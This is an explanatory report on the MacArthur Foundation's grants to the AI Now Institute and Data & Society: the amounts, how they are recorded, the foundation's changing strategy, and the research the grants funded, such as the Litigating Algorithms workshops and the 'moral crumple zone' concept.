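# MacArthur Foundation grants to the AI Now Institute and Data &amp; Society

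## The foundation, the two institutes and how the grants are recorded

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation is a private foundation in Chicago that makes grants to charities, universities and individuals. It has funded Data & Society since 2014 and the AI Now Institute since 2016. Both are research institutes in New York that study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other data-driven technologies affect people and institutions. Most of the money has been general operating support, which an organisation may spend on any of its work. The rest has paid for particular workshops, conferences and studies. MacArthur publishes its awards in an online grants database, but AI Now's grants are listed under other organisations' names because the institute was not a separate legal entity for most of its life.

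John D. MacArthur, the sole owner of the insurer Bankers Life and Casualty, left the foundation about $1 billion when he died in 1978. The foundation had assets of roughly $9.2 billion at the end of 2024, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Foundation FAQs*. It paid out $352 million in grants and programme-related investments that year, and it estimated its charitable spending for 2025 at $647 million.

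The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* justifies funding technology research on the grounds that AI in healthcare, finance and education can worsen inequities and create security risks, while the companies behind it answer to investors and not to the public. The programme of that name funds research, policy work and professional networks that aim to bring AI under democratic oversight through evaluation, auditing and accountability. It gives general operating support "whenever possible". Sears and Castleberry, the programme's director and programme officer, date its first field-building strategy to 2020, when both institutes had already been receiving MacArthur money for years.

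### The two institutes

Data & Society is the older of the two institutes. Its founder, danah boyd (who writes her name in lower case), is a Microsoft researcher whose work had focused on young people and social media. She sat on its board from 2013 to 2023, presided over the board until 2022 and remains an advisor, according to Data & Society's *danah boyd*. Before the institute existed, MacArthur had funded her doctoral research at Berkeley through an initiative on new media and learning, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* (January 2015). MacArthur's first two grants to the institute, both from 2014, came from a small fund for emerging and unproven causes that typically made around five awards a year. One paid for work on software that makes decisions in place of people. The other was for work on privacy and trust in Connected Learning, an approach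 to educating young people for the digital age that grew out of MacArthur's own grantmaking. It covers schools, libraries and museums as well as the internet.

Janet Haven has been executive director of Data & Society since September 2017. She was previously its director of programs and strategy, and before that spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, another large grantmaker (Data & Society, 2017). From 2022 to 2025 she served on the committee that advises the US executive branch on AI (Data & Society, *Janet Haven*).

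Data & Society's research relies on fieldwork. The 2024 entry on its page in the MacArthur Foundation's grants database, *Data & Society Research Institute*, describes three research programmes. AI on the Ground assesses the impact of AI systems. Labor Futures studies upheaval in the workforce through ethnography, which means observing the people concerned over a long period and talking with them. Trustworthy Infrastructure works with marginalised groups on how people build trust online.

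AI Now began as a symposium of the same name on the near-term social and economic effects of AI, which the Obama White House and the Information Law Institute at New York University (NYU) held on 7 July 2016. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group, co-chaired it, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, and a public session followed in the evening.

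Crawford and Whittaker then turned the event into an institute. NYU celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017, with six of its schools as partners, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. MacArthur was already providing funding by then. The AI Now Institute (2017) credited the foundation's support for a report it released that October, and listed its subjects as labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. Sources disagree about the founding year because Whittaker, in testimony to the House science committee, put it at 2016, the year of the symposium, while the institute now uses 2017.

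Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run AI Now as co-executive directors, and Whittaker, one of its two founders, is chief advisor. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, though both founders worked at technology companies in 2016. Data & Society's policy is less strict. In *Our Supporters*, it commits to refusing funding that would interfere with its work, but it does not rule out any class of donor.

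The two institutes differ most clearly in what they do with their findings. AI Now campaigns against commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies, and it looks for moments when pressure might change a decision. In December 2025 it launched a report on using policy to stop the expansion of data centres. In June 2026, according to its announcements, Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee and another staff member before a House subcommittee. By September the institute was advertising for a land use expert. The following month AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, urged residents to push back against the rapid rollout of AI.

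Data & Society was at first more reserved about taking positions than AI Now. In its 2016 entry for the institute, MacArthur wrote that "instead of taking a particular position on the issues it researches", Data & Society ensures that policymakers, companies, journalists and scholars have an informed debate. Data & Society now describes itself on its *About Us* page as a "research and policy institute" and lists shaping policy as an aim. The remaining difference is mostly that Data & Society starts with field research and then takes it to policymakers, while AI Now starts with an opportunity to influence policy.

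### How to read an entry

Each entry in MacArthur's database gives the grant's year, its duration in brackets, its amount and a paragraph about its purpose. The paragraph usually begins by describing the whole organisation and states what the money is for only in the last sentence or two, which often begin "The award supports" or "The award provides". The difference between the two parts matters most for small grants, such as a $40,000 grant to Data & Society in 2023. Most of that entry describes the institute's general mission, but the grant funded work on a single document, the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

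A grant's year and length do not show exactly when it began or ended. AI Now's main grant at NYU is dated 2017 and has a term of four years and three months, so it could have ended at any time from the spring of 2021 to the early spring of 2022. The Ford Foundation, which has also funded both institutes, gives the start and end months of each of its grants.

MacArthur also has no separate field for the type of grant, so the reader has to infer it from the wording. The Hewlett Foundation does have one, and its entry *Data & Society*, for a 2022 award, lists the type as "General Support/Organization". MacArthur's entries call the same kind of grant "general operating support", "general support" or, more recently, "flexible support". When the recipient is part of a larger body, only that part can use the money freely. General support for AI Now at NYU, for example, was for anything AI Now did,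 and the rest of the university had no claim on it.

The 2025 entry for AI Now is harder to classify. It describes flexible support "as it continues to build its work focused on AI, national security, and geopolitics". This could be an unrestricted grant with a note about what interested the foundation, or one intended for work on those subjects. The word "flexible" makes the first reading more likely, but not certain.

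Unrestricted money is also hard to trace, because nobody can tell from a general support entry which activities the grant paid for. According to its FAQs, MacArthur does not support political activities or attempts to influence specific legislation, yet in November 2026 AI Now addressed a statement to Congress on a named bill. These facts are compatible because US tax rules allow a private foundation to give a public charity general support that it has not earmarked for lobbying, even if the charity also lobbies.

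A project grant is easier to trace because it pays for one named activity. In 2019, for example, MacArthur funded a six-month Data & Society study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York.

Some entries are also labelled "X-Grant", short for expedited grant. The MacArthur Foundation's *Evaluation of our Expedited Grantmaking (X-Grants) Program* (2019) defines these grants. Staff launched the program as a pilot in April 2015 to answer requests for small sums quickly. A grant had to be between $1,000 and $30,000, go to a public charity or its equivalent, and pay for attending or convening a meeting, building knowledge and professional skills, or a small research project. The grantee had to finish the work within the calendar year of the agreement. MacArthur later raised the ceiling to $50,000. Its staff approve the applications, and the Institute of International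 Education, an outside contractor, administers the money.

X-grants were appealing because they were fast. One employee quoted in the MacArthur Foundation's *X-Grants Evaluation* (2018) said that an X-grant needed a one-page justification, while the normal process was "much more onerous". Of the grantees who answered a survey about 2016 and 2017, 55% had used the money mainly to hold a meeting.

An X-grant is therefore a project grant with lighter paperwork, but the database does not reliably identify X-grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* lists a 2018 workshop on litigation over algorithmic decisions, co-sponsored by AI Now, as an X-grant. Two follow-up workshops in 2019 do not have the label, although at $40,000 they also fell under the ceiling. No Data & Society entry has the label either, but eight of the fourteen are for $41,000 or less, and some of those may well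 have been X-grants. Staff also told the 2018 evaluators that they sometimes paid for conferences and events out of their administrative budgets, particularly when they wanted more control. Those payments would presumably leave no grant entry.

### Why AI Now's grants are scattered

Data & Society is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax code's category for charities, and MacArthur lists its grants to it on one page. AI Now has had three legal homes, and MacArthur lists each grant under the one it had at the time.

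AI Now was at first part of NYU, so the university was the grantee. NYU's page in the database has 23 entries going back to 2000, and five concern AI Now or its symposiums. The others cover subjects such as school evaluation, migration research and the Korean diaspora. The 2017 symposium is listed as an award to the Information Law Institute, and AI Now shared the 2018 workshop with another NYU centre and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A search of the page for large awards to "AI Now" would find only one of the five grants.

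When AI Now left the university in 2022, it began to manage itself but was not yet legally independent. It moved to Aspiration, a San Francisco charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives and administers grants for a project that is not itself a registered charity. The project chooses and carries out the work, but the grant is recorded under the sponsor's name because the sponsor is the legal recipient. The MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* therefore lists AI Now's 2025 award alongside awards for other sponsored projects, including the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Adding up the awards on that page would give a total for all of Aspiration's projects, not for AI Now alone.

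AI Now Institute Inc. is the third home. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile that a commercial site compiled from official records, dates the corporation's tax-exempt ruling to June 2025. In November 2025 the AI Now Institute's website still listed Aspiration as its fiscal sponsor. A year later the same page described AI Now as a 501(c)(3) organisation in its own right. Any MacArthur grant made since the change may therefore have a page under the new corporate name.

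The Ford Foundation's records show the same sequence of recipients. *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program*, approved in August 2019, went to NYU. In April 2022 Ford approved *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*, and the double name points to the institute's second home, Aspiration. Aspiration is the grantee of *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*, approved in March 2023. By November 2025 the recipient of *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* was AI Now Institute Inc.

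An entry in a grants database of this kind does not always mean that money was given. In February 2025, Ford logged another grant to Aspiration for AI Now, again titled *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*, with a two-year term and a total of $0. Ford gives no reason. It may have held the money back until the new corporation could receive it, which would fit the dates, but that is a guess.

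### Awards, payments and gaps

Counting entries is a poor way to count grants, because an increase may be recorded in the original entry or in a new one. Ford's 2023 award to Aspiration combines two decisions in one entry, an initial $300,000 and an increase of $275,000 in February 2024. MacArthur has recorded an increase as a separate entry at least once, in 2024, when it gave NYU $20,000 for a migration workshop and then $1,000 more so that another historian could join.

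Recent awards can also be missing. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced money for Data & Society that was not yet on the institute's database page in June, although by July Aspiration's page had two awards dated 2026. MacArthur also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans more than $500 million of AI-related giving over five years. Part of that will come from a common fund, which MacArthur has said will be managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that administers giving for other donors. A grant from the fund to either institute may never appear in the database under that institute's name, because it would be partly MacArthur's money but not a MacArthur award.

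The amount in a database entry is a commitment, which the foundation may pay over several years. Tax filings record the money paid each year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2023), its annual return for 2021, has a line for "Contributions, gifts, grants paid", and the $352 million that the foundation reports for 2024 is also money paid out. The database lists Data & Society's largest award, $1.4 million over three years, as a single figure under 2024. If MacArthur paid it in equal yearly parts, the filings would include about $467,000 in each of three years, and someone comparing one of those years with the database might wrongly conclude that two thirds of the grant was missing.

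## The amounts and stated purposes, grant by grant

MacArthur's database lists commitments of $1.89 million to AI Now between 2016 and 2025 and $4.76 million to Data & Society between 2014 and 2024. In February 2026 the foundation announced $2 million for AI Now and $500,000 for Data & Society. If the database figures don't already include those sums, the totals rise to $3.89 million and $5.26 million, or $9.15 million combined. This is a small part of MacArthur's giving, since the foundation paid out $561.6 million in grants and impact investments in 2025 alone.

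### AI Now

The MacArthur Foundation lists the first five awards below on its page for NYU and the 2025 award on its page for Aspiration, AI Now's fiscal sponsor at the time.

| Year | Length | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 months | $25,000 | The first AI Now symposium |
| 2017 | 4 months | $10,000 | The second symposium, at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017 |
| 2017 | 4 years 3 months | $1,500,000 | General support |
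| 2018 | 1 month | $15,000 | A workshop on challenging algorithmic decisions in court |
| 2019 | 5 months | $40,000 | Two more workshops on the same subject, in the US and the EU |
| 2025 | 1 year | $300,000 | Flexible support as AI Now builds its work on AI, national security and geopolitics |
| 2026 (announced) | Not given | $2,000,000 | Expanding work on national security and AI |

The 2017 general support grant makes up 79% of the recorded total. Its entry lists the institute's four subjects at the time, including "critical infrastructure and safety". The four grants for events total only $90,000, part of which supported a 2018 workshop that AI Now ran with two other organisers.

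Neither page lists an AI Now award dated between 2019 and 2025. The end date of the general support grant is uncertain, so the gap in MacArthur's recorded support lasted at least two years and nine months and possibly more than four years. The gap covers AI Now's departure from NYU and most of its time at Aspiration. MacArthur also funded AI-related work at NYU, giving the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law $250,000 in 2021 and $500,000 in 2024. Both awards were flexible support for the centre, which was planning a network on racial justice and AI in the criminal legal system. The centre had co-sponsored the 2018 workshop with AI Now, but the later awards were unrelated to the institute.

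### Data & Society

All fourteen recorded awards to Data & Society are on a single MacArthur Foundation page.

| Year | Length | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 years 4 months | $400,000 | Legal, economic and cultural implications of "intelligent systems" |
| 2014 | 3 years 6 months | $875,000 | Privacy and trust in Connected Learning |
| 2015 | 7 months | $25,000 | Two papers on who controls the public sphere "in the age of algorithms" |
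| 2016 | 2 years | $400,000 | General support |
| 2018 | 3 months | $10,000 | Two strategy meetings on the institute's own future |
| 2018 | 1 month | $2,000 | Attending a meeting of participatory civic media groups |
| 2018 | 2 years | $600,000 | General support |
| 2019 | 8 months | $12,000 | AI.Assembly, a workshop for artists, academics and technologists of colour and their allies |
| 2019 | 6 months | $41,000 | Wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York |
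| 2020 | 3 years | $900,000 | General operating support |
| 2021 | 1 year | $20,000 | First conference of the Platform Governance Research Network |
| 2023 | 9 months | $35,000 | The network's 2023 conference, held online |
| 2023 | 1 year | $40,000 | Research and policy analysis on implementing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 2024 | 3 years | $1,400,000 | General operating support |
| 2026 (announced) | Not given | $500,000 | Work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI |

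The four general support grants add up to $3.3 million, or 69% of the recorded total. Most of the rest is the $875,000 Connected Learning grant, which was for education policy rather than AI research. Without it, Data & Society's recorded total is $3.885 million.

The small awards for the two strategy meetings, the civic media gathering and the two conferences on how online platforms are governed also had little to do with AI. They totaled $67,000. Only three project grants, totaling $452,000, have AI or "intelligent systems" as their stated subject. Almost all of that money came from the first 2014 grant, which covered medicine, finance, transport and security. Inside Philanthropy reported that the institute planned to use it to write case studies and hold forums for policymakers. The 2015 papers and the ride-hailing study, which together received $66,000, concern automated systems but are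 not necessarily about AI.

General support could also pay for work outside AI. In 2020, two of the institute's four research tracks were media manipulation and health. It would therefore be wrong to describe the whole $4.76 million as AI funding, even after removing the projects that were plainly about something else.

Data & Society publishes a list of its funders, without amounts, that mostly agrees with MacArthur's database. Data & Society names MacArthur in nine of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. The listed dates suggest that the general support has been continuous, with awards for 2016 to 2018, 2019 to 2020, 2021 to 2023 and 2024 to 2026. The award that MacArthur dates to 2020 thus seems to have started in 2021, and the $1.4 million award seems due to run until about the end of 2026.

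Two items on the list have no obvious match in the database. The first, a third MacArthur grant in 2014, may be a small payment that never had an entry. The second is a mention of MacArthur in 2022, a year with no award in the database. It could refer to the grant for the April 2023 conference, if that money arrived early, or to an instalment of the 2020 grant.

### The grants announced in February 2026

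On 12 February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants to eight organisations. Aligned grants are those the foundation makes from its own money and counts towards Humanity AI. AI Now received $2 million, one of the three largest awards, alongside those to the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. Data & Society received $500,000, one of the two smallest.

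MacArthur described AI Now's $2 million grant as money "to help scale the organization's work on national security and AI". The $300,000 grant from 2025 has a similar description, so the $2 million could conceivably include it. The announcement does not mention the earlier award. The two grants are probably separate, because the 2025 grant was for a single year, a grant to scale up work implies that the work had already begun, and MacArthur announced the $2 million as money that AI Now "will receive". An entry for the grant with a date and a recipient would settle the matter. If the $2 million does include the $300,000, AI Now's total is $3.59 million instead of $3.89 million.

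Neither grant appears on the pages where MacArthur recorded its earlier awards to the two institutes. The two 2026 awards on Aspiration's page, of $500,000 and $600,000, are for other projects. MacArthur may have recorded AI Now's grant under the institute's new corporation.

The $2 million may also be less restricted than its stated purpose suggests. The AI Now Institute says its funding generally supports "broad research and policy goals" and is not earmarked for specific projects, and MacArthur prefers to give general operating support. But MacArthur separately funds "exploration" of AI, national security and geopolitics, and the announcement is consistent with either general support or a grant for that work.

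### Totals and yearly rates

Data & Society had a two-year head start on AI Now, and its early awards include the Connected Learning grant. The comparison is fairer if it starts in 2017, when AI Now became an institute.

| | AI Now | Data & Society |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded awards, all years | $1,890,000 | $4,760,000 |
| Recorded awards, 2017 onwards | $1,865,000 | $3,060,000 |
| With the 2026 announcements, all years | $3,890,000 | $5,260,000 |
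| With the 2026 announcements, 2017 onwards | $3,865,000 | $3,560,000 |

In recorded awards alone, Data & Society has received well over one and a half times as much as AI Now since 2017. Adding the amounts announced in 2026 puts AI Now about $300,000 ahead, assuming the $2 million is in addition to the 2025 grant. If the $2 million includes that grant, the two totals are within $5,000 of each other.

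AI Now's $1.5 million in general support averaged about $353,000 a year over its term. General support for Data & Society rose from $200,000 a year under the 2016 grant to $300,000 a year under the 2018 grant. The 2020 grant was 50 percent larger but also ran 50 percent longer, so the yearly amount stayed the same. It rose to about $467,000 with the 2024 grant.

For several years, MacArthur gave AI Now more unrestricted money per year than it gave Data & Society. Its support for AI Now then ended, while its support for Data & Society continued. Averaged over the nine years from 2017 to 2025, AI Now's two general support grants come to only $200,000 a year.

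The $2 million grant would change this considerably, but how much depends on the grant's length. It would provide about $667,000 a year over three years, or $400,000 a year over five, the period of Humanity AI's spending plans. Even the lower figure is more than either of MacArthur's earlier general support grants to AI Now.

### The pooled grants of May 2026

Three months after MacArthur's announcement, both institutes received awards from Humanity AI's common fund. MacArthur supplied only part of that fund's money, so these sums do not belong in MacArthur's totals. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in awards and another $10 million to be awarded through an open call. The Mellon Foundation published the same announcement, dated 12 May 2026.

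AI Now received $500,000 for policy research and strategies on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. MacArthur's own grant was for national security work, while this work is closer to what the institute had been doing for years.

The fund also committed $3 million to AI Civics, a new initiative that Data & Society leads. Its subject is how communities can have a say in the creation, deployment and use of AI, and its first phase will bring people together in libraries across the US. The sum is more than twice any single MacArthur award to Data & Society, but the institute may not keep all of it. The Digital Public Library of America is a partner in the first phase and presumably also a grantee, since the announcement refers to twelve grantee organisations but names only ten besides Data & Society.

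MacArthur's share of either award is unknown, because the announcement does not break the fund down by contributor and MacArthur's own notice of the awards does not give its share. The same work could also be counted twice. MacArthur's aligned grant to Data & Society was for civic engagement and public conversations about AI, which also fairly describes AI Civics. The two grants are funded separately, but they may well support the same staff and events.

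### Other funders

AI Now has always had large supporters besides MacArthur. The Ford Foundation approved its first $250,000 for the institute in October 2017, according to its *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate*. The money funded a new post to guide research on AI and civil rights. In 2019 Ford added $250,000 for research on AI's effects on rights and liberties, which ran until August 2021.

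Ford also kept funding AI Now after MacArthur's general support had ended, including in periods for which MacArthur has no recorded grants. Besides a grant approved in 2022, Ford committed $575,000 for February 2023 to March 2025, or about $265,000 a year. In November 2025 it made a one-year grant of $367,500 directly to AI Now's new corporation. Excluding the 2022 grant, Ford's awards total $1,442,500, compared with $1.89 million from MacArthur.

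The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *To study and build a research community* (2019) lists $1,999,053 to NYU for AI Now's founders, Whittaker and Crawford, and their colleague Jason Schultz, a law professor, to spend three years investigating where the datasets used to train and test AI systems came from. This was more than MacArthur's general support grant and covered a shorter period, but it was for one subject, so the institute could not have moved it freely to other work. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, also records $1.5 million to AI Now from the funder Luminate in 2017, though it lists the award twice, probably by mistake. If the amount is right, Luminate matched MacArthur's grant in the institute's first year.

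Data & Society has drawn on a wider group of funders, naming sixteen for 2024 alone. The Ford Foundation has given it three successive grants whose titles begin with *General support to advance public understanding of the social implications*. The first was worth $750,000 over two years from August 2019. The second was worth $650,000 over the next two years and was partly for the Labor Futures programme. The two grants averaged $350,000 a year, slightly more than MacArthur's $300,000 at the time.

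The third Ford grant, for June 2025 to May 2026, was meant to combine general support with money to strengthen the institution. The Ford Foundation lists it at $0, as it does one of its AI Now grants, but the listing does not show that Ford had stopped funding the institute.

The Hewlett Foundation's support has been smaller. In 2021 the foundation gave Data & Society $200,000 for its work on media manipulation, and that autumn it added $60,000 for diversity, equity and inclusion efforts. It then gave general operating support of $150,000 over 18 months in 2022 and $600,000 over three years in 2023. The 2023 grant is worth $200,000 a year, less than half the annual rate of MacArthur's current grant. The four Hewlett grants total $1.01 million.

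For a short time the Mellon Foundation paid more per year than any of them. The foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute, Inc* records $1 million over two years from November 2023, for a programme on trustworthy infrastructure and a repository of research rather than for general support.

### MacArthur's share of Data & Society's income

According to tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*, Data & Society had revenue of $6.61 million in the year to May 2025 and spent $6.67 million. MacArthur's general support of $467,000 a year would have covered about 7% of that spending. Losing it would hurt, but the institute could survive, particularly as it had net assets of about $10 million.

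Spending is a better measure of the institute's work in a single year than revenue. US charities generally record an unconditional grant as income when a funder promises it, even if the money arrives over several years, so revenue can rise or fall sharply while the work hardly changes. In the year to May 2022, revenue fell to $3.29 million from $6.19 million the year before, while spending rose to $5.25 million from $4.71 million.

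These swings matter less over a longer period. Data & Society reported about $62.8 million in revenue from the year ending May 2014, covered by its first filing, through the year ending May 2025. MacArthur's fourteen awards equal about 7.6% of that, but the two 2014 grants, which total $1.275 million, equal more than a quarter of the revenue reported in the first two filings.

The filings list John Palfrey, MacArthur's president since 2019, as secretary of Data & Society's board in the years to May 2015, 2016 and 2017, and as a former secretary in the next filing. The grant amounts are little evidence that this connection helped Data & Society. MacArthur had committed $1.7 million to it by the end of 2016, and the first general support grant of Palfrey's presidency, in 2020, kept the yearly rate the same. The rate did rise in 2024, but in 2026 AI Now received four times as much as Data &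 Society.

No similar calculation is possible for AI Now. NYU and then Aspiration included its income in their own accounts, and Holdings has no tax filing for the new corporation.

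## The foundation's strategy and the work the grants paid for

In January 2017 Eric Sears, who now directs MacArthur's Technology in the Public Interest programme, gave an early account of the foundation's reasons for funding work on AI. In *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Sears, 2017), he argued that the problems AI raised for the public were unlikely to get enough attention without philanthropy. He wanted people to find and reduce machine bias, which can do the most harm to historically disadvantaged groups. He also wanted AI systems to be understandable and accountable, and he wanted their developers and users to protect civil rights, civil liberties, security and safety.

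Sears's list was close to AI Now's agenda. When MacArthur gave the institute general support that year, its four subjects were bias, rights, safety and labour, and only labour was missing from the list.

The foundation was also willing to work with technology companies at this point. Sears joined the first board of the Partnership on AI, a new charity whose board had equal numbers of company and non-company members. He was much more distrustful of the industry in his later essays.

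### From equity and justice to audits

The strategy that began in 2020 covered more than AI. In a text updated in June 2022, the MacArthur Foundation said it aimed to "advance equity and justice" by strengthening an "ecosystem" of people and organisations working on the social effects of technology. It planned to support a wider range of organisations, connect them with each other, pay for research, help marginalised people gain political influence, and back advocacy for new rules. Groups led by or serving marginalised people were central to the plan.

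This approach favours general operating support, because a field needs organisations that outlast a single project. MacArthur gave such support to groups that typically contributed to at least two of its five approaches, and it made grants by invitation only. Data & Society's general support continued under this strategy while AI Now's lapsed, although AI Now did both research and policy work. The published strategy does not explain the difference.

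Early in this period, Sears argued that regulation was necessary but limited, because it mostly restricts what people can do with a technology and does not produce better technology. He wanted to fund "affirmative visions", meaning new ways to design and use technology in the public interest. One of his examples was the Distributed AI Research Institute, another MacArthur grantee.

Sears then turned his attention towards government in response to chatbots. In *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, written after the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, he expected the next three to five years to be "defining" for regulation. Technology companies were spending heavily on lobbying, and he thought private foundations had to support the civil society groups on the other side. He also planned to fund new work on geopolitics and AI, so MacArthur's interest in that subject predates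 its 2025 grant to AI Now.

Sears and Castleberry's essay announcing the current five-year strategy probably appeared between mid-October 2025 and 20 March 2026. It mentions Humanity AI, which the Omidyar Network announced on 14 October 2025. The new goal was on MacArthur's website by 20 March, when the reference site behind Longterm Wiki's *MacArthur Foundation* saved a copy.

The foundation now aims to strengthen "democratic oversight and innovation in the governance of AI" through evaluation, auditing and accountability. Sears and Castleberry define an evaluation as a broad assessment of a system's performance, safety and risks, and an audit as a more rigorous review, usually of whether the system complies with a defined standard or regulation. They expect companies to take part in both but do not trust them to set the methods, given the companies' "incentives and behaviors to date".

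The older goal named equity and justice as the end and left the means open. The current one names particular tools and says they should serve "public interest considerations", a broad phrase. The MacArthur Foundation's grant guidelines list human rights, equity, safety, security and accountability as examples, so equity has gone from being the programme's purpose to one of five considerations. The 2022 text also said that AI could reinforce racism, sexism and white supremacy, but the current strategy page has no such passage.

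MacArthur continued to change the wording after the launch. In the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the foundation said accountability should draw on the experiences of "communities most vulnerable to AI harms". It has since dropped that sentence, and the page now says oversight "helps expand who benefits from AI".

Sears offered a partial explanation in the MacArthur Foundation's *What Our Directors Learned from the Field in 2025*, which Longterm Wiki dates to 2 February 2026. He had spent the year talking to people in national security, cybersecurity, finance, healthcare, human rights and religious communities. Their concerns overlapped more than he expected, but their different vocabularies were a barrier. He concluded that changing the language could help build "unlikely coalitions" without giving up core values.

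Political pressure may also have played a part, since opponents of diversity programmes were dismantling them across the US at the time. But MacArthur still funded work to defend them. *Cash for crazymaking*, the Capital Research Center's hostile review of the foundation's giving, lists a $1 million grant in 2025 to a civil rights group that was fighting their removal. This makes it more likely that the foundation as a whole changed its vocabulary than its beliefs.

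The 2026 grants to the two institutes do not closely match the new strategy, since MacArthur announced them for national security work and civic engagement, not for audits.

### The Litigating Algorithms workshops

The research most clearly linked to a MacArthur grant is *Litigating Algorithms*, a pair of AI Now reports on court challenges to government software. Both reports acknowledge the foundation's support for the workshops behind them. The first workshop was at NYU's law school on 22 June 2018, according to the AI Now Institute's *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

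The organisers invited lawyers who had brought such cases, along with researchers and technical experts, and asked them how they had chosen their legal arguments and obtained evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) covers cases on disability benefits, teacher evaluations, criminal risk scores and DNA analysis. It describes the event as the first in the US to compare strategies for these cases across areas of law.

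The most successful argument was based on procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a chance to contest a government decision. In Houston, the school district had used a private company's software to judge teachers by their students' test scores. The company gave the teachers' expert only tightly restricted access to the system, and the expert could not work out how it reached its results. This helped the teachers' union win the right to a trial, because teachers could hardly contest a score that nobody could explain to them.

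An Arkansas case showed why access to the software matters. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Lawyers and experts who examined the code during the lawsuit found that it did not properly account for cerebral palsy or diabetes. The AI Now Institute distinguished between errors in the model of patients' needs, which correcting the code alone would not have fixed, and mistakes programmers made when they turned that model into software.

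In Washington, DC, public defenders challenged a test meant to predict whether a young person would be violent. The juvenile courts had used it since 2004. The defenders found only two studies of whether it worked, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. A judge ruled that the test had not been validated well enough to be part of expert testimony in the case.

The second report, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), is more sobering. It describes a follow-up workshop, held in June 2019, that looked at what these victories had achieved. The DC ruling had covered only one defendant. The judge had since left the juvenile court, and his successors were ordering the same test over defence lawyers' objections.

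In Arkansas, the lawyers had got rid of the algorithm after nearly three years of litigation. Before 2016, nurses could recommend up to eight hours of care a day, but under the algorithm most people could get five at most. Some were left lying in their own waste or developed bedsores. The state then brought in a new assessment that gave nurses some discretion again. About 30% of the people on the programme were found ineligible under it, although neither the eligibility rules nor their medical conditions had changed.

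Idaho had the best outcome, but even there the dispute continued. The state had cut the budgets of many adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and called the formula behind the cuts a trade secret. A court ordered officials to disclose the formula, found it unconstitutionally arbitrary and told them to fix it. A settlement gave people the highest budget available under the old tool until a new one was ready. Officials also had to consult the people affected, and the consultations led to proposed reforms of the whole programme, few of which concerned the formula. The state later asked for five more years, and the two sides went back to court over the timetable.

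Ritchie Eppink, the lead lawyer in Idaho, told the workshop he was unsure whether he should have challenged automated benefit decisions altogether. He had seen the software reduce human bias in some cases and reinforce it in others. It also raised some people's benefits and sharply cut others'. Richardson and colleagues concluded that litigation had at best paused "demonstrably bad ideas". They advised lawyers to judge success by changes in the agency and to combine lawsuits with organising and media campaigns.

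The 2019 workshop also covered criminal cases in which defendants struggled to find out what software the police had used. In Florida, officers photographed a man selling them $50 worth of crack cocaine, and an analyst ran the picture through a facial recognition system with more than 33 million photos. It returned Willie Allen Lynch and four other possible suspects. Lynch's match had one star on a rating scale of unknown reliability, and the others had none. His whole defence was that the police had the wrong man, but he never received the other photos. He was sentenced to eight years, and an appeal court upheld the conviction because he could not show that the photos would have changed the verdict.

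To avoid such cases, Richardson and colleagues recommended that prosecutors open their files to the defence whenever software had played a part. They also urged other states to copy Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue when data such as face scans are collected without their consent.

MacArthur's money paid for the workshops that produced the reports. It did not pay for the court victories in the first report, which lawyers had won before attending the workshops. In MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*, Rashida Richardson, then AI Now's director of policy research, said the aim was to find gaps and "bolster existing work" by advocates. It is much harder to establish whether the workshops helped anyone win a later case.

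### Moral crumple zones

Data & Society's first 2014 grant, for work on "intelligent systems", appears to have funded its Intelligence and Autonomy initiative. The initiative credited MacArthur in its publications, and its subject and dates fit the grant. Its best-known idea is the "moral crumple zone", which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish set out in a 2016 paper and developed in a 2019 journal article.

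A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they put the plane into a stall and never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objected to accounts that explained the crash by those mistakes alone. Automation had left pilots with less practice at flying manually, and it handed control back to them in especially difficult conditions.

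The idea matters for AI policy because officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. If that person lacks the time, information or authority to intervene, the main effect may be to shift blame onto them.

### What general support may have paid for

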